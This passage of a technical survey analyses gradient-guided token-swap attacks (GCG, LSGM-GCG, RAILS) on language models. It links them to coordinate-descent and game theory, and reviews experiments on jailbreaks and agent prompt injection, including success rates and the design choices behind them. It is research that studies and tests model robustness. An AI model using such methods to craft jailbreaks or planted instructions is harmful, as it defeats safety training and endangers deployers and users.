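The bound covers all three greedy rules: choosing the coordinate with the steepest slope, the longest step or the largest predicted decrease. A similar result holds for variables confined to an interval. Choosing the steepest slope only approximately weakens the bound by the same squared factor as in the smooth case.

*Glocal Smoothness* (Fox, Mishkin and colleagues, 2025) considers functions whose curvature has a global limit, $L$, and a smaller limit, $L_*$, that applies once the gap is small. In logistic regression, for example, the limit falls by a factor of about 25 when the model is more than 99 per cent sure of every training label. A method with fixed steps of $1/L$ cannot benefit from this, but a line search, which finds the best step length at each iteration, takes longer steps as the curvature falls. The paper proves that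 when gradient descent, coordinate descent and some other methods use a line search, the number of steps they need near the solution depends on $L_*$ instead of $L$.

Convexity is not strictly necessary. The derivations used strong convexity only to obtain inequalities that relate the size of the slopes to the gap, and one can assume such an inequality directly. Its Euclidean form is called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Some nonconvex functions satisfy it, and *Wasserstein Contraction of Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (2026) cites a 2016 proof that the greedy rule still converges on them. The condition does, however, rule out local minima above the global one, because the slopes at such a point would all be zero while the gap was positive.

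## Which parts of the theory survive when coordinates are tokens

The bounds for smooth problems assume that the search can change a variable by arbitrarily small amounts, but a token attack has to replace one whole token with another. The greedy rule still has a counterpart for tokens, because the loss is a smooth function of the one-hot entries and so still has slopes. The guaranteed rates don't carry over, and theory about searches over finite sets has to supply part of what is missing.

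### The linear score in terms of embeddings

The one-hot vector at each suffix position forms a block of variables, one per token in the vocabulary. Let $E_b$ be the embedding of token $b$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Raising the one-hot entry for token $b$ moves the embedding in the direction $E_b$, so the slope along that entry is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,b}} = g_i \cdot E_b$$

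The linear score of a swap from token $a$ to token $b$ is the difference between two such slopes:

$$s_i(b) = g_i \cdot (E_b - E_a)$$

Suppose that embeddings have only two entries, that the current token sits at $(1, 0)$ and that the gradient there is $(2, -1)$. A token at $(0, 1)$ has a score of −3. A token at $(-2, 3)$ lies in the same direction but three times as far away, and its score is −9. The gradient describes the loss only near the current embedding, however, so the larger prediction is also the less reliable one. If the slope changes at a rate of at most $L$ along the line between the two embeddings, the true change in loss $\Delta_i(b)$ satisfies

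$$|\Delta_i(b) - s_i(b)| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\|E_b - E_a\|^2$$

The possible error grows with the square of the distance, so it is nine times as large for the far token as for the near one. For a model built from smooth operations, some finite $L$ holds throughout the region between the embeddings, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful.

In a smooth problem, the steps shrink as the search approaches the minimum, and the error of the linear prediction shrinks with them. The distances between tokens stay fixed during an attack, so the score's error behaves like the fixed additive error that Nutini and colleagues found dangerous late in a run, when the remaining gains are small.

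### The largest predicted gain at a position

The greedy rule compares one partial derivative per coordinate, but a suffix position has tens of thousands of partial derivatives. The Frank–Wolfe method offers a way to reduce these to a single number. It minimises a function over a bounded convex set by finding the point in the set where the current linear approximation is lowest, then moving part of the way towards it. The Frank–Wolfe gap is the decrease that the linear approximation predicts for the whole move. *Minding the Gaps for Block Frank-Wolfe Optimization of Structured SVMs* (2016) uses the fact that this gap is a sum of block gaps when each block of variables has its own constraint set.

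For a token attack, the set at each position contains all lists of non-negative weights on the vocabulary that add up to 1. Its corners are the one-hot vectors of real tokens. A linear function on such a set is always lowest at a corner, so the best point is a real token, and the block gap is

$$G_i = \max_b \left(-s_i(b)\right)$$

This is the largest decrease that the linear score predicts for any token at position $i$. It is never negative, because keeping the current token scores zero. It is zero only when no swap at that position has a negative score.

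The block gap $G_i$ is the nearest counterpart of the absolute value of a partial derivative. In a smooth problem, that absolute value is the largest decrease that the linear approximation predicts for a move of length one along the coordinate. The block gap is the largest decrease that the approximation predicts for a token swap at position $i$. A token version of the Gauss-Southwell rule would therefore change the position with the largest $G_i$. The length of the gradient block would be a poor substitute for the gap, because if all the slopes at a position equal 5, the gradient is long but every swap has a score of zero.

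The gaps also bound the distance to the minimum when the function is convex. Such a function lies on or above its linear approximation, so its minimum is at most the total gap, $G_1 + \dots + G_n$, below the current value. *Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Structural SVMs* (Lacoste-Julien, Jaggi and colleagues, 2012) proved that updating one randomly chosen block at a time closes this gap at a rate similar to that of the full method, with less computation per iteration. The proof doesn't carry over to token attacks because it assumes a convex function and steps of adjustable length, and a token attack has neither.

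### Small steps and convexity

Let the search move a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from token $a$ to the best-scoring token $b$, and write $C$ for $L\|E_b - E_a\|^2$. Smoothness then guarantees a decrease of at least

$$\gamma\, G_i - \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\, C$$

If $G_i$ is smaller than $C$, the best fraction to move is $G_i/C$, which guarantees a decrease of $G_i^2/(2C)$. This decrease is always positive and has the same form as the one-step guarantee for smooth coordinate descent. A swap fixes $\gamma$ at 1, so the guarantee becomes $G_i - C/2$, which may be negative. With $G_i = 0.4$ and $C = 2$, moving a fifth of the way lowers the loss by at least 0.04, but a complete swap could raise it by as much as 0.6.

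The loss of a language model is also not convex in the embeddings, which pass through many nonlinear layers. Convexity would not be enough to restore the rates, though, as a very small example shows. Suppose that a suffix has two positions and that the vocabulary contains only the tokens a and b. The four possible suffixes have these losses:

| | Second token a | Second token b |
|---|---|---|
| First token a | 3 | 4 |
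| First token b | 4 | 1 |

From aa, either swap raises the loss to 4. The suffix aa is therefore a single-swap local minimum, a suffix whose loss no single swap can lower. The best suffix, bb, is two swaps away.

Now let $u$ and $v$ be the weights on token b at the first and second positions, so that $u = v = 0$ corresponds to aa. The following function has the same four losses at the four real suffixes:

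$$f(u, v) = 3 - 2u - 2v + 3u^2 + 3v^2 - 4uv$$

The function is strongly convex, and its only minimum is at $u = v = 1$, which corresponds to bb. Coordinate descent with fractional weights lowers the function from 3 to about 2.67 on its first move and to about 1.74 on its second, and converges to bb. A search that can make only improving swaps never leaves aa. So a search that can't take small steps can get stuck even on a function that satisfies every assumption of the smooth theory.

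The example also shows how the linear score can mislead:

| Swap | Linear score | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| aa to ab | −2 | +1 |
| ab to bb | −6 | −3 |
| ab to aa | −4 | −1 |
| bb to ab | 0 | +3 |

The true change in loss is always 3 higher than the score, because the function curves upwards equally in both directions. The score ranks the two swaps from ab correctly, but at aa it predicts a decrease when the loss actually rises.

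A different function, $3 + u + v - 4uv$, has the same losses at the real suffixes and is linear along each position, so its scores are exactly right for every swap of one token. The score's accuracy therefore depends on how a model responds to fractional mixtures of tokens, which no real prompt contains. Only measurement can show whether the score is useful in practice.

The smooth rates relied on steep slopes to guarantee progress. At the suffix aa, both block gaps are 2, so the slopes are steep and a better suffix exists, but no swap makes progress. The smooth bounds therefore don't predict how many steps such a search takes. Any advantage of one selection rule over another must come from how gains happen to be distributed over the available swaps.

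### What remains of the guarantees

The maximum-improvement rule compares the measured losses of all single swaps and picks the lowest. Its definition applies to tokens unchanged because it doesn't depend on slopes or small steps, and no other single swap can make more progress in the same step. With tokens, however, the rule no longer guarantees a minimum amount of progress when a better suffix exists.

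Finite termination also survives if the search accepts only swaps that lower the loss. Such a search cannot return to an earlier suffix, and the number of suffixes is finite, so it must stop. If it tests every swap before stopping, it ends at a single-swap local minimum. A search that tests only a shortlist can stop earlier, at a suffix that some swap outside the shortlist would improve. Requiring a minimum decrease per swap puts a useful limit on the number of swaps, because the token-forcing loss cannot fall below zero. From a starting loss of 30, a search that accepts only decreases of at least 0.01 makes at most 3,000 swaps.

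GCG does not have this guarantee, because it can accept a swap that raises the loss. This can be an advantage. If the batch contained every swap, GCG would move from aa to ab, raising the loss to 4, and then to bb. It would then keep stepping away from bb and back again, so the attacker has to record the best suffix found.

Similar results exist for integer programs, in which variables can take only whole-number values. *The blockwise coordinate descent method for integer programs* (Jäger and Schöbel, 2019) compares the global optimum with solutions that no change to a single block of variables can improve. It proves that the method reaches a global optimum on matroid polytopes, which describe sets with a particular exchange property. Choosing one token for each position is a simple case of this structure. If every token added a fixed amount to the loss, one pass over the positions would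 find the best suffix. The losses in the two-token example do not add up in this way, so the result cannot extend to an arbitrary loss.

*A Customized Augmented Lagrangian Method for Block-Structured Integer Programming* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies problems whose variables are each 0 or 1 and are grouped into blocks, as in vehicle routing and train timetabling. When the algorithm minimises exactly over each block in turn, the objective never rises and can take only finitely many values, so the search stops at a solution that cannot be improved by changing any single block. This need not be the global optimum. The proof assumes the constraints are simple enough for the algorithm to solve each block's problem exactly.

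Wang and colleagues also analysed a cheaper update that uses only the gradient. It minimises the linear prediction plus a penalty on the squared distance moved, and a step-size parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. For one-hot vectors, every swap has a squared length of 2, so the update changes a token only if

$$s_i(b) < -\frac{1}{\tau}$$

If $\tau$ is small enough, every change lowers the objective, but if it is too small, no swap passes the threshold and the search stops. If $\tau$ is too large, the search may never settle. In a smooth problem, reducing the step size makes progress slower but safer, whereas here it can stop progress. The proof that the objective falls also requires a known limit on how fast the gradient changes. Wang and colleagues can calculate this limit from the matrix of constraints, but there is no such formula for a language model.

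### Positions as players in a game

Game theorists have studied the same kind of search. In their terms, each position is a player, each token is an action, and all players share the same loss. A player's best response is the token that minimises the loss while the other positions stay fixed. In a pure Nash equilibrium, no player can reduce the loss by changing only its own action, so each equilibrium is a single-swap local minimum. Games with a shared loss are the simplest potential games, a class in which one function tracks every player's gain from changing its own action.

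*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and Mungo, 2023) found that the order of play has essentially no effect on whether best responses converge in potential games. The order can still affect how quickly the search finishes and which equilibrium it reaches. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) studied the second effect for two players with the same number of actions. Each equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which best responses lead to it, so a new starting point can lead to a different equilibrium.

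The average speed of best-response search is known exactly for random potential games, in which the loss of each combination of actions is drawn independently from one distribution. If the players take turns in a fixed order, the search takes an average of about 1.78 best responses per player, including the final check that no player can improve. With the 20 positions of a suffix as the players, this is about 36 best responses, of which at most about five change a token on average. With a vocabulary of 32,000, they would take roughly 1.1 million forward passes. In the limit of many players, no other order is faster on average. The worst case for this suffix under the same fixed order is about $10^{87}$ best responses.

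The fast average depends on the losses being independent, which is unrealistic for language models. Two suffixes that differ in one token share the other 19, so their losses are likely to be related. If all losses were independent, testing one suffix would give no information about its neighbours, and a search by swaps could do no better than testing random suffixes. About one suffix in 640,000 would also be a single-swap local minimum, or roughly $10^{84}$ of the $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. A real loss may have far fewer or far more such minima, depending on how strongly the positions interact.

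Without any assumption about the losses, even reaching a local minimum can be hard. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) notes that finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game is PLS-complete even when every player has only two actions. PLS is a class of search problems in which an algorithm can efficiently check whether a solution is locally optimal and, if not, find a better neighbour. PLS-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and researchers generally believe that no algorithm solves them efficiently. So there is probably no selection rule that quickly reaches a single-swap local minimum for every possible loss. This is a worst-case result, and local minima may be much easier to find for the losses that language models produce.

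Game theory also covers block updates. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) analyses a procedure in which every player responds at once to the others' previous actions. If the actions stop changing, the players have reached an equilibrium, but the actions may keep changing forever. Suppose the two-token search starts at ab. The first position's best response to b is b, and the second position's best response to a is a, so the suffix becomes ba. The next update turns ba back into ab. The search alternates forever between the two worst suffixes, although either change alone would have lowered the loss.

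Random timing can break such cycles. *Distributed best response dynamics with high playing rates in potential games* considers players that update at random moments and take time to compute their responses, so one may start before another finishes. These overlaps can temporarily worsen the outcome, but the paper proves that the players still eventually reach an equilibrium.

### First improvement and best improvement

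Little is known in theory about the quality of the local minimum that a search reaches, so researchers have compared selection rules by experiment. A best-improvement search, like the maximum-improvement rule, examines every neighbour of the current solution and takes the best. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) describes first improvement as drawing a neighbour at random and accepting it if it is better. GCG falls between the two because its candidate batch contains many random neighbours, but far from all of them.

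In *First vs. Best Improvement* (1999), Hansen and Mladenović compared these rules on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Each move replaced two links of the tour with two others. First improvement gave better tours on average from random starting tours, but best improvement was better and faster when a greedy method had already built a reasonable tour. To explain why best improvement did worse from random tours, they suggest that a later move can easily remove one of the new links when one is very short and the other fairly long, but that two short links are much harder to remove. The move that helps most now can therefore leave fewer good moves later.

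Other researchers often applied this finding to unrelated problems without testing it. In *First-improvement or best-improvement?*, Aloise, Moine and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on four problems and corrected the measure of success. The original study had divided the difference between the two results by the first-improvement result, but dividing by the best-improvement result could reverse the conclusion. The 2024 study instead divided by the objective value of the shared starting solution. The table gives the share of its statistical tests that favoured each rule; the remaining tests were inconclusive.

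| Problem and type of move | Start | First improvement better | Best improvement better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, replace two links | Random | 92% | 4% |
| Travelling salesman, replace two links | Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Weighted MAX-SAT, flip one variable | Random | 88% | 2% |
| Weighted MAX-SAT, flip one variable | Greedy | 25% | 75% |
| Clustering, move one point | Random | 86% | 10% |
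| Clustering, move one point | Greedy | 60% | 35% |
| Scheduling, exchange two jobs | Random | 24% | 71% |
| Scheduling, exchange two jobs | Greedy | 41% | 46% |

Of the four problems, weighted MAX-SAT is the closest to a token attack. The search sets each variable to true or false to satisfy logical conditions with the largest total weight, and each move changes one variable. The results follow the same pattern as those for the travelling salesman problem, but the scheduling results from random starts contradict it, and Aloise and colleagues conclude that no general rule exists. The type of move also matters. When moves replaced three links of a tour instead of two, the share of tests favouring first improvement from random starts fell from 92 to 54 per cent.

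These experiments ran each search until it reached a local optimum and compared the final results. A token attack usually stops after a fixed number of steps, which favors rules that make fast early progress. Its usual starting suffix is a row of identical punctuation marks, which is neither random nor produced by a greedy method. The results are good evidence that choosing the largest immediate decrease need not lead to the best final solution, but they don't show which rule a token attack should use.

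### Sampling with gradients

The discrete theory closest to GCG comes from statistics, where the aim is to draw random states $x$ with probabilities proportional to $e^{f(x)}$. If $f$ is the negative loss, low-loss states are the most likely. Gibbs sampling, the standard method, redraws one variable at a time while the others stay fixed. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, point out that this method wastes much of its computation. In images of handwritten digits, for example, most pixels belong to the background or the inside of a stroke and hardly ever change. The useful changes are at the edges of the strokes, and where those edges are depends on the current image.

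A better sampler would favour changes that raise $f$, but finding them exactly requires evaluating $f$ for every possible change. Grathwohl and colleagues estimate the effect of every change from one gradient. For one-hot vectors, their formula is the same as the linear score. Their sampler chooses the variable and its new value together, with probability proportional to the exponential of half the estimated change in $f$. A test then accepts or rejects the proposal using the true change in $f$ and the probability of the reverse move. GCG also uses the gradient to propose changes and an exact evaluation to decide, but this sampler is more likely to choose the positions where the predicted gains are largest.

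Grathwohl and colleagues proved that the estimate reduces the sampler's efficiency per step by no more than a constant factor. Compared with the same sampler using exact differences, the efficiency is at least about

$$c = e^{-\frac{1}{2} L D^2}$$

times as high, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $D$ is the length of the longest move. For one model of interacting magnets on a grid, $c$ is 0.67 regardless of the size of the grid. In one-hot terms, a token swap has $D^2 = 2$, which gives $c = e^{-L}$. If $L$ were 10, the guarantee would be about 1 in 22,000. The theorem is thus informative only when the function is nearly linear over the length of a swap. Grathwohl and colleagues note that several smooth functions can describe the same discrete problem and recommend the one whose gradient changes most slowly. An attacker has no such choice, since the architecture of the target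 model determines the function.

In experiments, the sampler performed far better than the older general methods. On a model of digit images with 784 pixels, its samples were as good as those of a specialised method that can update all the pixels at once, and better than those of ordinary Gibbs sampling. Each step took about twice as much computation as the simplest Gibbs step. Methods that moved through fractional states and converted the results back did not scale beyond 200 variables. However, the sampler has to visit states with the correct frequencies, so it sometimes accepts a worse state, whereas an attacker needs only one suffix with a low loss.

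Samplers that change one variable at a time are also hard to extend to larger moves. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) reports that methods derived from Gibbs sampling, including these samplers, need much more computation to change more than about five variables in one step.

### Six predictions for token attacks

The following predictions are inferences from the theory, not theorems. Each depends on properties of the loss that only experiments on language models can establish.

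1. Imperfect gradient rankings still help if their errors are moderate. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true change, the swap with the best score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best available swap. An attack that measures the true loss of many candidates can tolerate larger errors, because it needs only one good swap among them. The benefit should decline late in a run, when the gains still available are smaller than the errors.

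2. Scores corrected for step length beat raw scores. The raw score favours tokens with distant embeddings, for which the linear prediction is least reliable. The error bound suggests adding a penalty proportional to $\|E_b - E_a\|^2$, and dividing the score by the distance is a simpler correction with a similar purpose. Neither should help much if all the candidate tokens are about equally far from the current one.

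3. Searching all positions beats fixing one when gains are uneven. Suppose that the best swap at one position lowers the loss by 1 and the best swap at each of the other 19 lowers it by 0.1. A search that fixes a random position and finds its best swap gains 0.145 on average, while a full search of all positions gains 1. With a limited candidate batch, spreading the trials over all positions leaves fewer for each, so the advantage should shrink or disappear when the gains are similar.

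4. Block updates help when positions interact weakly. The effect of two swaps together is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term. If this term is small, an attack can combine several improving swaps and make the progress of several steps at once. If it is large, changes that help separately may do harm together, as in the cycle between ab and ba. Strong interactions can also make a joint change the only way to improve, as at aa, but finding the right pair is difficult. A 20-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 195 billion possible changes to two positions.

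5. Deterministic greed stalls where some randomness does not. A search that always tests the same top-ranked swaps and rejects any increase in loss will repeat the same failed tests forever. Drawing candidates at random lets it find improving swaps with lower scores. At a true single-swap local minimum this is not enough, and the search must also accept an occasional increase in loss, change several tokens together or start again elsewhere. A deterministic rule that accepts increases can still return to the same minimum again and again. Too much randomness would discard good swaps, so a moderate amount should work best.

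6. The ranking of rules depends on the cost of selection. A rule that lowers the loss by 0.10 per step with 512 forward passes makes more progress per step than one that gains 0.06 with 128. At equal compute, however, the second rule takes four steps for each step of the first and gains up to 0.24. Comparisons at an equal number of steps should therefore favour thorough selection more than comparisons at equal compute do.

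## How well the gradient predicts the effect of a token swap

A swap changes the model's attention weights, which changes the inputs to every later layer, so the linear score is only approximate. GCG tests hundreds of swaps, but Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that with an accurate gradient, a search could take the top-ranked swap without testing any others.

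Because of those tests, the gradient only has to put enough useful replacements on the shortlists, as Ciosek and colleagues note, and doesn't have to rank the swaps correctly. The shortlists must therefore contain a larger share of good swaps than a random sample of the vocabulary would. The first prediction was that moderately wrong scores would achieve this, at least until late in a run.

### Comparing scores with true losses

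*Faster-GCG* (2024) compares the gradient's ranking of candidate tokens with their ranking by true loss. The search ran for 100 steps on a one-token suffix, with a shortlist of 64 tokens. At every tenth step, the researchers measured the true loss of every token on the shortlist. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.044, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With 640 measurements, chance alone would often produce a value that large. Adding a penalty for distant tokens raised the agreement to 0.285.

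The low figure concerns only tokens that the gradient had already selected, so the gradient may still be useful for choosing that shortlist from the whole vocabulary, even if it predicts little within it. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found this pattern in *ADAPT* on a harmless task, using token swaps to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Within the gradient's shortlist, improving swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but across the whole vocabulary they were more common among better-ranked tokens.

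Another sign that the gradient carries some information comes from a 1,000-step run of GCG. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best swaps in that run usually replaced tokens whose own slope was positive, which is where the linear score predicts the largest gains.

Li and colleagues examined where in the model the linear prediction fails. They took a suffix that GCG had optimised against Llama-2-7B-Chat, altered its tokens at random several times, and recorded the loss and the internal representations each time. At each layer, they compared the loss with a linear prediction based on the gradient at that layer. The correlation exceeded 0.8 after the 14th of the model's 32 layers. At the middle layer, however, the prediction was very weak when they used only the representations of the suffix tokens, and much better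 when they used the last token of the prompt. This suggests that the gradient predicts the loss well once the suffix's effect has reached the positions that determine the model's output. Much of the error probably arises earlier, between the swapped embedding and those positions.

### Gradient-chosen against random candidates

None of these measurements shows whether using the gradient improves the whole search. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested this in *May I have your Attention?* by removing the gradient. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in data that a model is processing, such as a web page. They wanted to know why GCG almost always fails against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes a model to ignore such instructions.

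The experiment compared two searches that differed only in where their candidates came from. Both started from the same random 20-token suffix and changed it for 500 steps. At each step, they measured the true loss of 512 candidates and adopted the one with the lowest. For each position, the guided search drew candidates from the 256 tokens with the best gradients, as GCG does, while the unguided search drew them from 256 random tokens. The 50 test prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of ordinary instructions with accompanying text, and the target was one harmless word.

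For each prompt, Pandya and colleagues subtracted the lowest loss of the unguided search from the lowest loss of the gradient-guided one, so a negative difference means the guided search reached a lower loss. They repeated the experiment with up to five starting suffixes per prompt and averaged the differences. With one start, the mean difference over the 50 prompts was 0.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4. With more starts, the mean changed to −0.1 and then −0.2, and the standard deviation fell to 3.5 and then 2.5.

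Pandya and colleagues conclude that GCG does not significantly outperform an unguided greedy search. The differences between the two were spread roughly symmetrically around zero, so each method beat the other about equally often. Large differences on single prompts disappeared when the researchers averaged more runs, so those differences came mostly from the starting suffix and other randomness. The average loss curves of the two searches also stayed very close throughout. This contradicts the first prediction, that GCG would have a clear advantage early on and a smaller one later.

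The experiment does not rule out an effect of the gradient. With 50 prompts and a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about −0.9 to 0.5. At the lower end, the guided search would make the target about two and a half times as likely as the unguided search would. Some attackers would consider that worthwhile, though it would be a small gain for a method built around the gradient.

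In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) made the same comparison with models that act through software tools. They ran their tests in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with email, files, messages and bank accounts. An attack succeeds only if the model carries out the attacker's planted instruction, which AgentDojo checks by inspecting the environment afterwards. The search changed 30 tokens, 15 before the planted instruction and 15 after it, over 800 steps with 256 candidates per step.

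On Qwen3-4B, random candidates succeeded in about 33 per cent of tests and gradient-chosen candidates in about 25 per cent. Hofer and colleagues also found that at least one of four independent attempts succeeded on about 67 per cent of tasks with random candidates and 50 per cent with gradient-chosen ones.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that random candidates are better. The comparison covered two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, which contain 40 combinations of user task and planted action in the main evaluation, so a gap of 17 percentage points is only about one and a half standard errors. In one of the two groups, the planted instruction succeeded about a quarter of the time without any optimised tokens, so some of the success there did not come from the search. Hofer and colleagues also built their attack on Pandya and colleagues' code, so the two experiments may share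 errors. Hofer and colleagues say that random search performed comparably and sometimes better, which fits the data.

### RAILS, a search without gradients

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes RAILS, a method that does not use the gradient. RAILS generates a batch of random single-token swaps, measures the loss of each and adopts the best. In this basic form, it is the same as the unguided search of Pandya and colleagues. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works when an attacker cannot run a backward pass, and it can optimise one text against several models with different vocabularies.

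Nurlanov and colleagues compared the basic version with GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each method had a 20-token suffix, about 250,000 loss evaluations and one final attempt. The basic version succeeded in 42 ± 4 per cent of cases and GCG in 45 ± 5 per cent.

The complete method, RAILS, reached 80 per cent in the same comparison. The extra success comes from a modified loss and a new way to choose the final suffix, not from random proposals. The loss assigns a fixed, large penalty to every target token after the model's first mistake. Because the penalty is constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, but a search that measures losses directly can use it. The selection step records every suffix tested, picks 100 of them, checks the model's full replies with a classifier and submits up to 20 that passed.

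Removing the modified loss lowered success only from 80 to 77 per cent, and allowing one submission instead of 20 lowered it to 78 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing among the stored suffixes. GCG could also store suffixes and choose among them. Nurlanov and colleagues' main results show 90 per cent success for RAILS on this model and 44 per cent for GCG, but that gap reflects the selection step and a larger search more than the absence of a gradient.

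### Changing the gradient inside the model

If gradients made no difference, changing how the model computes them would make no difference either. Li and colleagues found a large effect. Their method, LSGM-GCG, relies on the structure of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer consists of a long series of residual blocks. Each block receives a representation $z_m$, computes an update $R_m(z_m)$ and adds the two:

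$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$$

The module that computes the update is either an attention layer or a small feed-forward network. The unchanged copy of $z_m$ passes along what engineers call the skip connection. A gradient that travels backwards through the block therefore has two parts, one for each route. LSGM-GCG multiplies the module's part by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\partial z_{m+1}}{\partial z_m} \approx I + \gamma\,\frac{\partial R_m}{\partial z_m}$$

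where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary gradient. The true losses stay the same, and so do all the other steps of the attack. The change affects only which swaps enter the candidate batch.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, with 20 suffix positions and 500 steps. They counted how often the model reproduced the target text exactly, which measures the search itself better than judging the full reply would. The smaller batch in the table contained 20 candidates drawn from the top 4 tokens at each position, except for Phi-3-mini, where it contained 160 drawn from the top 64.

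| Model | GCG, batch of 512 | GCG, smaller batch | LSGM-GCG, smaller batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60% | 54% | 72% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 58% | 37% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95% | 73% | 93% |
| Phi-3-mini | 70% | 60% | 75% |

At the smaller batch size, the altered gradient raised the exact-match rate by 15 to 20 percentage points on every model. LSGM-GCG performed about as well as ordinary GCG did with the much larger batch. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one run took 3 minutes instead of 85.

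Reducing the other part of the gradient, which travels along the skip connection, lowered the match rate to zero. This confirms that the gradient determined the outcome in this setting, but it doesn't show that random candidates would have failed. With 4 tokens on each of 20 shortlists, the search can choose from only 80 swaps per step. A misleading gradient confines it to 80 bad ones, which is probably worse than a random draw from the whole vocabulary. Li and colleagues did not test random candidates.

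To explain the improvement, Li and colleagues compared the two parts of the gradient after 100 steps of GCG. In most blocks, the parts pointed in partly opposite directions, so adding them cancelled some of the signal. To find which route carries the effect of a swap, they changed one token at random, recorded the output of each route in a block, and inserted one of these outputs into a run with the original prompt. Replacing the skip connection's output changed the loss far more than replacing the module's. They infer that the effect of a swap travels mainly along the skip connections, and that the gradient along them predicts it better. Some of the difference is unsurprising, since a skip connection carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while a module adds a single update.

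They also tried replacing the gradient at a middle layer with the direction in which the search had already moved the representation. Doing this for all tokens lowered the match rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54 to 44 per cent, but doing it for one well-chosen token raised the rate to 70 per cent, and to 87 per cent when combined with LSGM. In these experiments, the quality of the gradient clearly affected the match rate.

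### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek and colleagues replaced the gradient with an estimate that requires no backward pass. For each model, they ran GCG on a set of training prompts and recorded an intermediate representation of each suffix together with the true gradient. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the direction of the gradient from the representation. During an attack, the search uses the formula to fill the shortlists but still chooses among the candidates by true loss.

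The attacks ran for 25 steps with a shortlist of 64 tokens per position. On HarmBench, another standard test set, the predicted gradient did as well as the computed one, within the margin of error:

| Model | Computed gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |

One explanation is that the formula captures what matters in the gradient. Another is that the search hardly depends on the gradient, in which case any source of candidates would have given similar results. Ciosek and colleagues' random baseline, a single random suffix with no search, succeeded in 6 per cent of cases on Qwen2.5-3B and 8 per cent on Llama-2-7B. They state that this is not a version of GCG with random candidates, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

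Their attacks on embeddings change the embeddings directly by small amounts, following the gradient without comparing the losses of several candidates. In a ten-step attack on Qwen2.5-3B, attacks using computed gradients succeeded in 72 per cent of cases, and those using predicted gradients in 19 per cent. In a related test on the same model, the predicted and computed gradients agreed on the sign of only about 60 per cent of the entries, where chance would give 50. The attack therefore worked much less well with a rough estimate of the gradient when nothing corrected it. The token attack measures true losses, which may hide the same weakness. This comparison is only suggestive, because the token and embedding attacks used separately trained formulas and different objectives.

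With the predicted gradient, the search also processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second, which means that computing gradients had taken between a third and two thirds of the running time. This is surprising because GCG normally spends nearly all its time on forward passes. Ciosek and colleagues used the default batch size of their GCG implementation but do not state what it was. With a batch of 512, the time saved would probably be much smaller.

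### Why the findings disagree

A better gradient raised exact matches by 15 to 20 points in one set of experiments, but removing the gradient made little difference in three other comparisons. The published results rule out some of the possible explanations.

The studies used different targets. Pandya and colleagues used a single word, Hofer and colleagues a sentence in which the model agrees to act, and the other studies the opening of a compliant reply. The gradient might help less when the target is short. But RAILS and LSGM-GCG both sought a compliant opening from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and their results still differ on how useful the gradient is, so the type of target does not fully explain the disagreement. It may still affect how large the gradient's advantage is, but none of these studies compared random and gradient-chosen candidates on more than one type of target. Hofer and colleagues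 compared two types, but only with the gradient.

Fine-tuning a model to resist an attack could leave it with gradients that no longer point towards successful inputs. The experiment by Pandya and colleagues might reflect this, since they ran it to explain why GCG fails against SecAlign, although their description does not name the model. But Hofer and colleagues found random candidates competitive with gradient-chosen ones on Qwen3-4B, which had no such defence, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had only ordinary safety training. The result therefore does not require defensive fine-tuning. Whether such training makes gradients less useful remains a conjecture. A direct test would compare the two kinds of candidates on the same model before and after the training.

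Whether the searches are compared at equal steps or equal compute hardly matters here, so this distinction does not explain the results. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the computation in a step with 512 candidates. Pandya and colleagues gave both searches the same number of steps and candidates. Nurlanov and colleagues gave both the same number of loss evaluations, which is almost the same. LSGM-GCG also took the same time as ordinary GCG at the smaller batch size.

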